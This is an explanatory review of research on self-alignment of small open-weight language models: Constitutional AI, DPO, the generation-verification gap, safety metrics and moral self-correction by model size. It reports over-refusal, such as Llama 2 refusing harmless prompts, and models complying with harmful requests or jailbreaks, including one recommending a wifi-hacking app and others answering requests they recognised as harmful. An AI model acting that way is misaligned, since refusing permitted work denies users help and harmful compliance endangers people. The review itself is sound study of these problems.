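# Does self-alignment make small open-weight language models safer, and does the gain depend on how capable the model is?

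## What is self-alignment, and what does it ask of a model?

Self-alignment means training or prompting a language model to behave more safely, using text or judgements that the model itself produced. In the more usual approach, people write good answers for the model to imitate, or choose between pairs of its answers, often tens of thousands of times. In self-alignment, the model does much of this work. The developer supplies harmful requests and a short list of written principles. The model drafts answers and criticises or ranks them, and the developer then trains it on the results.

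The first such methods used large models. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, used a model with about 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) turned a model with 65 billion parameters into an assistant using fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, including 16 written principles and five worked examples. Many open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and retrain, are far smaller, at roughly 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. How well self-alignment works on them is an open question, because the quality of the training text depends on the model being trained.

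### Before self-alignment starts

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters so that these probabilities fit the training text. The number of parameters is only a rough guide to capability, because two models of the same size can be trained on text that differs greatly in amount and quality.

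Pretraining comes first and takes the most computation. The model learns to predict the next token, training on trillions of tokens. As Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, the resulting pretrained model continues text in the manner of its training data and has no particular tendency to follow instructions. Given a question, it may produce an answer or a list of similar questions.

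Supervised fine-tuning closes most of that gap. Developers collect requests $x$ with good answers $y$. They score the model on each pair by

$$\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\dots+\log p_T}{T}$$

and adjust the parameters $\theta$ to make the average score over all pairs as high as possible. Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer's $t$-th token after the request and the tokens before it. Every token counts equally, so the model learns an answer's flaws along with its merits. That matters once the answers come from the model itself.

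A model with this further training in conversation is called a chat model. It may also have had safety training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of safety training, in which the model is fine-tuned further on harmful requests paired with refusals. Many developers add reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The chat model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before this step. Self-alignment can begin at any of these points, and "starting model" below means the model just before self-alignment.

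### One request through Constitutional AI

Bai and colleagues began with a chat model trained with human feedback only to be helpful. Such a model obeys harmful requests, and the method used its bad answers as input.

One of their examples is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model's first answer recommended an invented app. The researchers then appended a fixed instruction to identify ways in which this answer was harmful, unethical or illegal, among other faults. The model wrote a critique saying that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may break the law. A further instruction asked for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model produced a revision that advised against the idea and warned of legal trouble. Finally, the researchers discarded the first answer and the critique and joined the revision to the original request, creating a training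 example that pairs a harmful request with a safe answer.

The new pair has the same form as the old one, so the cycle can run again. Bai and colleagues ran it four times per request, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. The first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and later ones changed less. Sometimes the model wrote a critique when it should have written a revision. The researchers fixed this by adding worked examples to the prompt.

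They put 182,831 harmful prompts through this cycle, 42,496 written by people and the rest generated by a model. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it would not learn only to object. In comparisons, crowdworkers judged the fine-tuned model less harmful but also less helpful than the helpful-only chat model.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one, received both answers as options A and B, along with a principle such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one. The researchers used the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the label, so that a narrow preference counted for less than a clear one. They trained a preference model on these labels to score any answer, then used reinforcement learning to move the fine-tuned model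 towards answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Crowdworkers found the resulting model markedly more harmless than the one from the first stage, and it rarely evaded sensitive questions. With too much training, however, it became harsh or added stock phrases of comfort to most of its answers.

### Training on a choice without reinforcement learning

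Reinforcement learning of this kind is expensive. According to Wang and colleagues, the standard version keeps four models in memory at once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train on the same sort of choices with neither a preference model nor reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

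Each training item is a request $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. In the wifi case, $y_w$ is the answer that advises against hacking. The terms work as follows:

- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a whole answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training.
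- $s(y)$ is the logarithm of their ratio. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss takes this quantity for the preferred answer and subtracts the same quantity for the rejected one.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the method holds the model to the reference. With a large $\beta$, a small shift in probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss.
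- $\sigma$, the logistic function, squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1, which one can read as the model's implied probability that the preferred answer is the better one.
- The negative logarithm turns that number into a penalty, close to zero when the model ranks the pair correctly with confidence and large when it ranks the pair the wrong way round. Training lowers the average penalty over all pairs.

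At the start of training the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the implied probability is 0.5, which gives a loss of about 0.693. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the harmful one, the implied probability rises to about 0.535 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

The formula follows from the older method. Rafailov and colleagues started from the aim of earning high reward without straying from the reference model, and the best possible model for that aim has an exact formula. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and divided by a number $Z(x)$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\,[\,s(y)+\log Z(x)\,]$, with $s(y)$ now taken for that best model. $Z(x)$ depends only on the request,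 so it cancels under the usual assumption that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference in their rewards. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the limit on drift remains implicitly, through the reference model.

DPO has a weakness that matters for self-alignment. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, which can widen while both become less likely and an answer outside the pair becomes more likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) had two chat models with some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each write two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model marked which answers were refusals, and these counted as preferred. For over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals, so DPO was making one refusal less likely in favour of a similar one. After training,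 the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for the Llama model and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the Gemma model. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most in the model's internal representations, the refusal rate rose instead. A model that already refuses most harmful requests will tend to write pairs of similar answers, which its developer has to filter out.

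### Three abilities

The loop rests on three abilities, and a model may have one without the others.

The model has to write at least some safe answers. Fine-tuning on revisions helps only if the revisions are safer than the drafts, and a model learns little from a choice between two answers if both explain how to break into the wifi. Safe answers can be rare, though. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model a written specification of good behaviour and had it write 16 answers to each training prompt. They kept the best answer that met every section of the specification and dropped the prompt if none did. A developer can also make safe answers more common with refusal steering, which means adding an instruction to refuse when the model writes its answers and leaving it out of the training prompt.

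Sorting the answers requires a separate ability, recognising which of them are harmful. The model uses it both to critique answers and to choose between A and B. Mistakes are hard to notice because a wrong label looks just like a right one, and DPO will then raise the probability of the harmful answer. A model can also be better at writing safer answers than at recognising what is wrong with harmful ones. Bai and colleagues found that even their 52-billion-parameter model often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its first answers.

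Then the model has to learn from the result without losing its other skills. Bai and colleagues mixed helpful answers into the fine-tuning data for this reason. The worst outcome is model collapse, in which a model trained on its own writing degrades, for example into endless repetition. At 27 billion parameters, the loss of other skills can be small. SIGMA's fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a test of compliance with harmful tasks that involve tools from 22.6 to 14.8, while its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 85.2% to 82.0%. However, Zhang and colleagues assumed that the starting model could already reason well.

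Many "self" methods rely on an outside source for one of these jobs. Constitutional AI took its harmlessness labels from a separate feedback model and its helpfulness labels from people. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure on Llama 3-8B and used OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o to choose between the answers. In SIGMA, a single model writes the tasks, marks the answers and does the learning, but the specification is adapted from published documents, including Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Who does the judging affects what an experiment can prove. If a small model becomes safer by training on GPT-4o's choices, it can evidently write some safe answers and learn from them, but the experiment hasn't tested whether it can recognise harm itself.

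### How researchers measure safety

The commonest measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Lower is safer. For $n$ prompts $P_i$, a model $L$ and a judge $J$ that returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J\big(L(P_i);P_i\big).$$

The "attack" may be a jailbreak, which is an elaborate trick to get around safety training, or simply the harmful request unchanged. The judge may be a person, a search for phrases typical of refusals, or another model. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels an answer safe or unsafe.

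Each of these choices changes the reported rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two rates are comparable only if both measure the same underlying quantity well. A difference in counting alone can make a comparison invalid. If a model gives a harmful answer on 5% of independent tries, a tester who asks once per prompt will report about 5%, and a tester who asks 20 times and counts any success will report about 64%. A fall in the rate within one experiment, with the same prompts, judge and counting method before and after training, is therefore much better evidence than a difference between two papers.

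Multiple-choice harmlessness scores measure how often a model recognises the better of two possible replies to a conversation, so guessing scores 50%. Bai and colleagues used 438 such comparisons, 221 from earlier work and 217 harder ones that mostly test subtle harms, and found that accuracy rose with model size. A model that scores well can still write a harmful reply when a user asks for one.

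Researchers use helpfulness scores to measure how much less helpful a model becomes after safety training. Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers which of two models' replies was more helpful and converted the votes into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. Only the differences between Elo scores are meaningful. MT-Bench is a cheaper option, in which a strong model marks answers to two-turn questions out of ten. Some researchers also test knowledge or instruction-following.

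Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests. The standard test for it, *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. One safe prompt asks where to buy a can of coke, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model treated it as a request for illegal drugs. With its original system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), that model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with the most unsafe prompts in the set. Xue and colleagues trace over-refusal to refusal triggers, which are phrases in the training requests that a model learns to associate with refusing, whatever the request means.

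Attack success rate and over-refusal should therefore be read together, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on the first and the worst possible score on the second. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) mentions that XSTest's prompts may have become less challenging for the best models. The SIGMA model refused only 1.2% of the safe prompts before any self-alignment and 0.8% to 1.6% after it. A recent model's low score on XSTest is thus weak evidence that training did no harm.

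Finally, an improvement can be stated as an absolute or a relative reduction. If the attack success rate falls from $a$ to $b$, the absolute reduction is $a-b$, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is $(a-b)/a$. A fall from 50% to 40% and a fall from 20% to 10% are both 10 points, but the first removes 20% of the harmful answers and the second removes 50%. Zhang's headline reduction of 40.8% on Llama 3-8B is relative, and corresponds to a fall from 71% to 42%, or 29 points. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between a small model and a large one when they start from different rates, and a model that starts at 8% cannot fall by 10 points.

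## Why might a weak model be unable to improve itself?

In self-alignment, a model learns from answers it could already write. The written principles are the only outside guidance on which answers are good, so the model can improve only by choosing well among its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a testable theory. It studies a loop in which a model writes many answers to each request, judges every answer itself, and trains on those that pass. The theory applies to any task with better and worse answers and gives the conditions under which the loop fails.

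### The generation-verification gap

Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers that a model $f$ writes. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, this is simply the share of right answers. Let $f_w$ stand for the same answers after the model has reweighted them by its own scores, for instance by throwing out every answer with a low score. The generation-verification gap is

$$\text{gap}(f)=J(f_w)-J(f).$$

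No retraining has happened at this point. The gap measures how much better the selected training data are than the model's ordinary output.

A model that is already right 99% of the time can't have a gap above one percentage point, however well it judges. Song and colleagues therefore also defined a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement. For a single request $x$ it is

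$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f,x)=\frac{J_x(f_w)-J_x(f)}{U_{\max}-J_x(f)},$$

where $U_{\max}$ is the best possible quality. The relative gap of the model is the average over all requests.

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in 40% of its samples and gives a harmful answer in the other 60%, and count a refusal as 1. Acting as its own judge, it passes 90% of the refusals and 20% of the harmful answers. Out of 100 answers, 36 refusals and 12 harmful answers survive, so 75% of the kept data are refusals. The gap is 35 points out of a possible 60, which makes the relative gap 58%. Other starting points and other judges give very different results:

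| Refusals before filtering | Refusals passed | Harmful answers passed | Refusals after filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 20% | 75% | +35 | 58% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 40% | 40% | 60% | 31% | −9 | −15% |
| 0% | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 90% | 20% | 4% | +3 | 3% |
| 95% | 90% | 20% | 99% | +4 | 77% |

In general, if $p$ is the share of refusals and the judge passes a share $a$ of the refusals and $b$ of the harmful answers, the relative gap is

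$$\frac{p\,(a-b)}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

It is positive only if $p$ is above zero and $a$ is larger than $b$. These are the first two of Song and colleagues' three conditions, that the model's answers vary in quality and that its judgement carries information about which are better. A judge that passes half of the safe answers and half of the harmful ones does no better than chance, and one that passes harmful answers more often than safe ones makes the training data worse than no filter would. If the model never refuses, even a perfect judge has nothing to select, which is the problem refusal steering is meant to solve.

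The third condition is faithful retraining, which means the new model has to reproduce the quality of the filtered answers. If it falls short by at most $\varepsilon$, its improvement is at least the gap minus $\varepsilon$. Song and colleagues consider this shortfall usually small, so a weak model is more likely to fail one of the first two conditions.

### Results from mathematics

To measure the gap, Song and colleagues tested pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They avoided chat models because differences in later training would have made the comparison less clear. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question in two mathematics tests, GSM8K (1,320 school-level word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder problems), and then judged each answer once. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its final result was correct.

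The researchers tried several ways of judging. In multiple-choice judging, the score is the probability the model assigns to "Correct" rather than "Incorrect". In reasoned scoring, the model writes a short justification, then gives a mark from 1 to 10. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs.

Their best-known conclusion is that small models cannot improve themselves, but their full GSM8K results are more mixed. They name Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B as models whose gap was zero or negative under nearly every way of judging. Qwen-1.5 0.5B fits that description. But with multiple-choice judging that kept each question's top-rated 30% of answers, the gap was 4.6 points for Qwen-2 0.5B and 2.3 for Llama-2 7B. With reasoned scoring, both models' gaps were below one point, and multiple-choice judging with a strict fixed cut-off gave Qwen-2 0.5B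 a gap of −6.6. So even very weak models can have some usable judgement, but it depends heavily on how the developer asks for it. Larger models can have the same problem, since Qwen-1.5 14B had a gap of −5.6 under one version of multiple-choice judging.

Reasoned scoring was steadier. These are the GSM8K results when an answer needed a mark of at least 8 to pass:

| Pretrained model | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
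|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.6% | 0.25 | 0.4% |
| Llama-2 13B | 21.6% | 0.97 | 1.8% |
| Llama-2 70B | 48.4% | 3.44 | 12.2% |
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 0.64 | 1.6% |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 2.78 | 10.0% |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 1.97 | 13.7% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.08 | 14.3% |

Within each family, the relative gap rises with model size. Song and colleagues plotted it against pretraining compute and suggested that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The absolute gap had no such trend, and in the Qwen-2 family it was largest at 1.5 billion parameters. A smaller model can have a larger relative gap than a bigger model from another family, as Qwen-2 1.5B did by a wide margin over Llama-2 13B.

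The rise in the relative gap is weaker evidence of better judgement than it seems, because the gap also depends on the model's starting performance. In the refusal example, the same judge produces a relative gap of 3%, 58% or 77%, depending only on how often the model refuses to begin with. A larger model that solves more problems would therefore show a larger relative gap even if it judged no better than a small one.

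In a second experiment, Song and colleagues separated the effects of writing and judging ability by having one model judge another's answers, using the Llama-2 and Qwen-2 families. Stronger judges produced larger gaps when the writer was held fixed, while stronger writers produced smaller gaps when the judge was held fixed, presumably because their mistakes are harder to spot. So judgement improves with capability, at least in mathematics.

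The pattern was less reliable in the chat models tested. The Llama-2 chat models followed it, though there were only three, but the Qwen-1.5 and Qwen-2.5 chat models did not. This seriously limits the result because much of self-alignment starts from chat models.

### Later studies of model size

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, ran the whole loop, including the retraining, on Gemma 3 chat models. The models solved logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. Each model marked its own solutions several times, and the researchers used DPO to train it on pairs of one solution it had marked right and one it had marked wrong. Accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% for the 4-billion-parameter model, but only from 7.8% to 8.4% for the 1-billion-parameter model. Qi and colleagues suggest that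 a model needs a starting accuracy of about 30% on these puzzles before its judgements do more good than harm. They tested no model with a starting accuracy between 7.8% and 31.0%, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range, if there is a sharp threshold at all.

A smaller model did improve in Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*. They had Qwen3 models that had already gone through post-training write eight solutions to each question and put every solution through three different checks, with five judgements per check. A solution entered the training data only if it passed every time. The average gains on new test questions, in percentage points, were:

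| Model | Mathematics | Science | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.6 | 2.7 | 5.0 |

The smallest model gained in all three subjects, although it got slightly worse on one of the two science tests. The 4-billion-parameter model gained most in two of the three subjects, so larger models did not always gain more. Lee and Liang think the fixed set of questions may have been too hard for the weakest model and too easy for the strongest. The strict filter was important, because the 4-billion-parameter model ended up worse than it started when it trained on its unfiltered coding answers. Using the full set of checks instead of a plain question about correctness raised its average gain in mathematics from 4.9 to 8.4 points. It therefore seems too strong to say that models below a billion parameters cannot improve themselves,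 though their gains are small and need careful filtering.

Both of these studies used problems with a definite right answer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested story writing, where quality is a matter of taste. A frozen copy of each starting model compared pairs of stories by written criteria, and the model in training earned reward for winning. After training, Qwen3-0.6B beat its starting version in 54.6% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change, and the figure rose steadily with model size to 75.2% at 14 billion parameters. Professional annotators also preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to those of its starting version 70.5% of the time. The trend with size again applies within one model family, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 76.4%, above the largest Qwen model.

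Refusal steering has the same structure as self-distillation, in which a model receives extra help in its prompt, such as a worked solution, and then learns to answer the same way without it. In refusal steering, the help is an instruction to refuse. Self-distillation depends on how well a model can use what is in its prompt, and small models tend to be worse at this. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), self-distillation did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on science questions at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) compared self-distillation with a standard form of reinforcement learning and found a clear advantage for larger Qwen3 models, a slight one for smaller models, and a disadvantage for the older Qwen2.5-1.5B.

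A small model can improve from its own training signal but gain less than it would from a larger teacher. In *SD-Search* (2026), which trained models to answer questions with a search tool, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points over a baseline from its own signal and 3.7 from a much larger teacher. The two were level at 3 billion parameters, and from 7 billion the model's own signal was better. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) also attributes the weakness of self-distillation in small models to the poor quality of their own supervision, and recommends using a larger model from the same family to supervise them.

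*A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback* (2026) comes closest to testing the theory directly. Before training, the paper measured how much better each of four Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, performed with the help than without it. This difference predicted the models' final improvement with a correlation of 0.99. Four models are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that size matters because it affects how good a model's own training signal is. A developer could measure that signal before paying for training.

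### Why repeated rounds stop helping

Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, starting each round from the improved model. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds on GSM8K and within about four on MATH. It did not last noticeably longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. With multiple-choice judging, the 7-billion-parameter model's gap was nearly gone after one round.

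The likely cause is a loss of variety in the model's answers. After several rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model was more likely than before to find the right answer within a few tries, but less likely to find it within many. On some questions it had settled on a wrong answer that its judge accepted. Variety did not shrink when the true answers replaced the judge. It still shrank with a 72-billion-parameter judge, so even a much stronger judge does not remove the problem if it makes mistakes.

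Qi and colleagues' puzzle experiments show the same slowdown. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 31.0% to 40.7% in the first round, 43.3% in the second and 44.1% in the third. When the second round used true answers in place of the model's own judgements, accuracy reached 53.2%. The model could evidently still learn, but the quality of its judgements was holding it back. In the mathematical model in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025), improvement also slows as the difference between solving and judging ability shrinks, and some of that difference may remain unused at the end.

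Motwani and colleagues delayed the plateau by adding a new criterion every 100 steps. Their 4-billion-parameter model kept improving past 1,000 steps, whereas training against a fixed list of criteria stopped helping within a few hundred. People wrote the criteria, so the loop included some outside guidance. The written principles of self-alignment could play a similar role, although this experiment did not involve safety. A plateau is milder than the model collapse that Zhang found with Llama 3-8B.

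### From mathematics to refusals

None of these gaps concerns refusals, and other tasks in *Mind the Gap* suggest that the mathematics results may not carry over. On trivia questions the gap was below one point for every model, because a model that does not know a fact can hardly check it. Small sudoku puzzles are easy to check by rule, yet only a few of the largest models had a substantial gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from filtering, while the Qwen-2 models with at most 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing. Small models may therefore be unable to check answers even on tasks where checking is easy in principle.

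Training can change this. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to models from four families, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. All the models learned to recognise a fact as true before they could state it. If something similar holds for safety, a model may go through a stage when it can recognise a safe answer but rarely writes one, and the gap between the two abilities would be largest then.

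Refusals are probably easier to judge than mathematics, because many contain stock phrases and the judge does not have to follow a long calculation. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) compared two automatic judges with human labels on 185 answers. Their agreement with the human labels was 0.92 and 0.95 for refusal, but only 0.78 and 0.76 for whether an answer was harmful (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) similarly found that two judges gave stable results on over-refusal but quite different ones on harmful compliance. Filtering for refusals should therefore be more reliable than filtering for harmlessness in general.

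Some chat models also appear to have judgement they don't use. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) found that models of 7 to 9 billion parameters often recognise that a disguised request is harmful but answer it anyway. On one set of these requests, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 84% as harmful and resisted only 8%.

Stock phrases can mislead a judge, however. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) count an answer as compliance if it gives harmful help, even if it opens with an apology or an ethical warning. A judge that looks only for the apology would rate such an answer safe. They also found that, after fine-tuning on human labels, 7-billion-parameter models could match much larger judges, with over 80% agreement with people. A model of that size can evidently learn to judge answers, but self-alignment relies on the model already having that skill.

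Tests of models on their own answers are less encouraging. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, found that the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 labelled nearly all responses to harmful requests as refusals, including some that were not. Such a judge passes almost everything, so the gap is close to zero. In *SalamahBench* (2026), the Arabic model Fanar 2 sorted another model's answers into four safety categories with 65.6% accuracy, but its accuracy on its own answers was only 38.3%. The two sets of answers may have differed in difficulty, but the result suggests that a model that judges others well may not judge itself well.

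The theory should therefore apply to refusals better than any particular model-size limit found on mathematics tasks does. Self-improvement depends on how often the starting model refuses and how well it tells refusals from harmful answers, and safety training can change both without adding parameters. Judging which of two answers is less harmful is harder than recognizing a refusal, and the tests of 7- and 30-billion-parameter models described below examine that ability directly.

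If $J$ measures quality only by whether the model refuses harmful requests, filtering will push the model towards over-refusal. Avoiding this requires a judge that can also recognise whether a request is harmful, which is harder than detecting a refusal.

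## Is there a size below which models cannot correct harmful answers when asked?

The simplest way to get safer answers from a model is to ask for them, with no retraining. Two of the training methods, refusal steering and the revision step of Constitutional AI, also depend on asking, because they train on what the model writes when instructed to be safe. An influential early study put the cut-off for following such instructions at 22 billion parameters, which would make every model in the 0.5 to 13 billion range too small.

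### The evidence for 22 billion

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested eight sizes of an Anthropic chat model, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained to be helpful using the same human feedback. They asked each question on its own, with a request to avoid bias, and with that request plus a prompt to reason in writing before answering. They called the ability to respond to such requests moral self-correction, although the request came with the question and the models had no earlier answer to correct.

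One experiment used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ), a set of 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one of them, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a taxi, and the model has to say who was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the text settles it, so the right choice is "unknown". The bias score on such ambiguous questions is

$$s=(1-a)(2b-1),$$

where $a$ is the share of "unknown" answers and $b$ is the share of the other answers that fit the stereotype. With no request to avoid bias, the score stayed near 0 until the models reached 22 billion parameters, then rose to about 0.20. A model would get that score if, for example, it chose "unknown" half the time and the stereotype in 70% of the remaining cases. At 175 billion parameters, the request cut the score by about 43%, and the request with written reasoning cut it by about 84%.

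Another experiment used Winogender, a test in which a model fills in a missing pronoun, as in a sentence about a nurse whose shift is ending. Ganguli and colleagues measured how closely the model's use of female pronouns tracked the real share of women in each occupation. Without a request, the correlation was about 0.6 at every model size. The request lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. When the largest model also wrote out its reasoning, the correlation fell close to 0, mostly because the model used "their".

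The last experiment varied only a student's race in a question about whether a law professor should admit the student to a course. Below 52 billion parameters, race made almost no difference, with or without a request to be fair. At 52 billion, the model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students when given the question alone, and about 5 points more likely when the prompt also included the request.

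More human-feedback training helped on BBQ, especially in the largest model, but had no clear effect on Winogender. On the admissions task, it made the 175-billion-parameter model overshoot when asked to be fair. The model had a 15-point bias against Black students after 50 training steps, treated students equally at about 600, and had a 10-point bias in favour of Black students at 1,000.

Ganguli and colleagues concluded that self-correction emerges at 22 billion parameters. They suggested that models of this size can correct themselves because they follow instructions well enough and have learned enough about concepts of harm, such as stereotyping, from their training text.

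But two of the three experiments could hardly have found self-correction in a smaller model, because the smaller models had almost no measured bias to correct. This didn't make them fair in any useful sense. They chose "unknown" less often than the larger models did, and they scored near 0 because their wrong answers fell about equally on both sides, as random guesses would. Manduru and Domeniconi (2025), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, call this vacuous neutrality and found signs of it in recent chat models of 0.5 to 5 billion parameters. All nine models they tested had low bias scores, yet Llama-3.2-3B scored below 9% on a standard measure of accuracy for ambiguous questions about age and nationality. The case for a threshold therefore rests mainly on Winogender, where models of every size had a bias to correct. Even there, the next size down was 13 billion parameters, so the threshold could lie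 anywhere between the two sizes.

### A counterexample at 3.8 billion

In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024, appeared at a workshop in 2025), Liu, Xue and colleagues repeated the test on seven open-weight models: GPT-2 (355 and 774 million parameters), OLMo (1 billion), Phi-3 (3.8 billion) and Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion). They used Winogender and four BBQ categories, keeping only the ambiguous questions. They counted an answer as fair if it used "they", "their" or "them" on Winogender, or "unknown" on BBQ.

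Every model from 3.8 billion parameters upwards gave fairer answers when asked to avoid bias. Among the smaller models, OLMo got worse, and the two GPT-2 models scored about 0 because they could not keep to the answer format. Phi-3, which had safety training, scored higher on BBQ than all three Llama-2 models, including the one with 70 billion parameters, both before and after the request.

To find out what the smaller models lacked, the researchers varied how specific the request was on Winogender:

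- The vaguest version asked for an answer that was not biased and did not involve gender stereotyping. It already helped Phi-3 and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 a good deal.
- A more specific version mentioned stereotypes about occupations. It improved the smaller models further and brought the 70-billion-parameter model close to a perfect score.
- The most specific version told the model to answer with "they". Every model from 3.8 billion parameters upwards then scored perfectly.

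So the smaller models could follow an instruction, but they needed more of the answer spelled out. They were also worse at reasoning about bias. Written reasoning helped the 70-billion-parameter model on every task, but it sometimes helped and sometimes hurt the smaller ones. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was given a text that mentions a man with a briefcase and a man in a wheelchair, and was asked who could not understand a discussion. Prompted to think about how to avoid stereotypes, the model concluded after reasoning that it was the man in the wheelchair.

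When asked to be biased, the Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters both gave less fair answers on every task, so larger size did not protect against bad instructions. Phi-3 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 gave less fair answers on some tasks and fairer answers on others.

Liu and colleagues propose 3.8 billion parameters as the new threshold, but the models they tested differ in much more than size. GPT-2 and OLMo-1B are pretrained models, so their failure is weak evidence of how a chat model of the same size would do. The experiment does show that 22 billion is not a general minimum.

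### Correcting by answering "unknown"

On ambiguous questions alone, a model can get full marks by answering "unknown" every time. BBQ also has a clear version of each question, in which the text gives the answer. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested both versions on two chat models with 7 billion parameters and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. These are the percentages of correct answers, with a simple average of the two in the last column:

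| Model | Prompt | Ambiguous | Clear | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Question only | 44.9 | 44.0 | 44.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short added phrase about bias | 57.7 | 33.3 | 45.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Written reasoning about bias | 62.0 | 32.7 | 47.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Question only | 35.9 | 77.3 | 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Short added phrase about bias | 90.0 | 17.1 | 53.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Written reasoning about bias | 85.3 | 37.1 | 61.2 |
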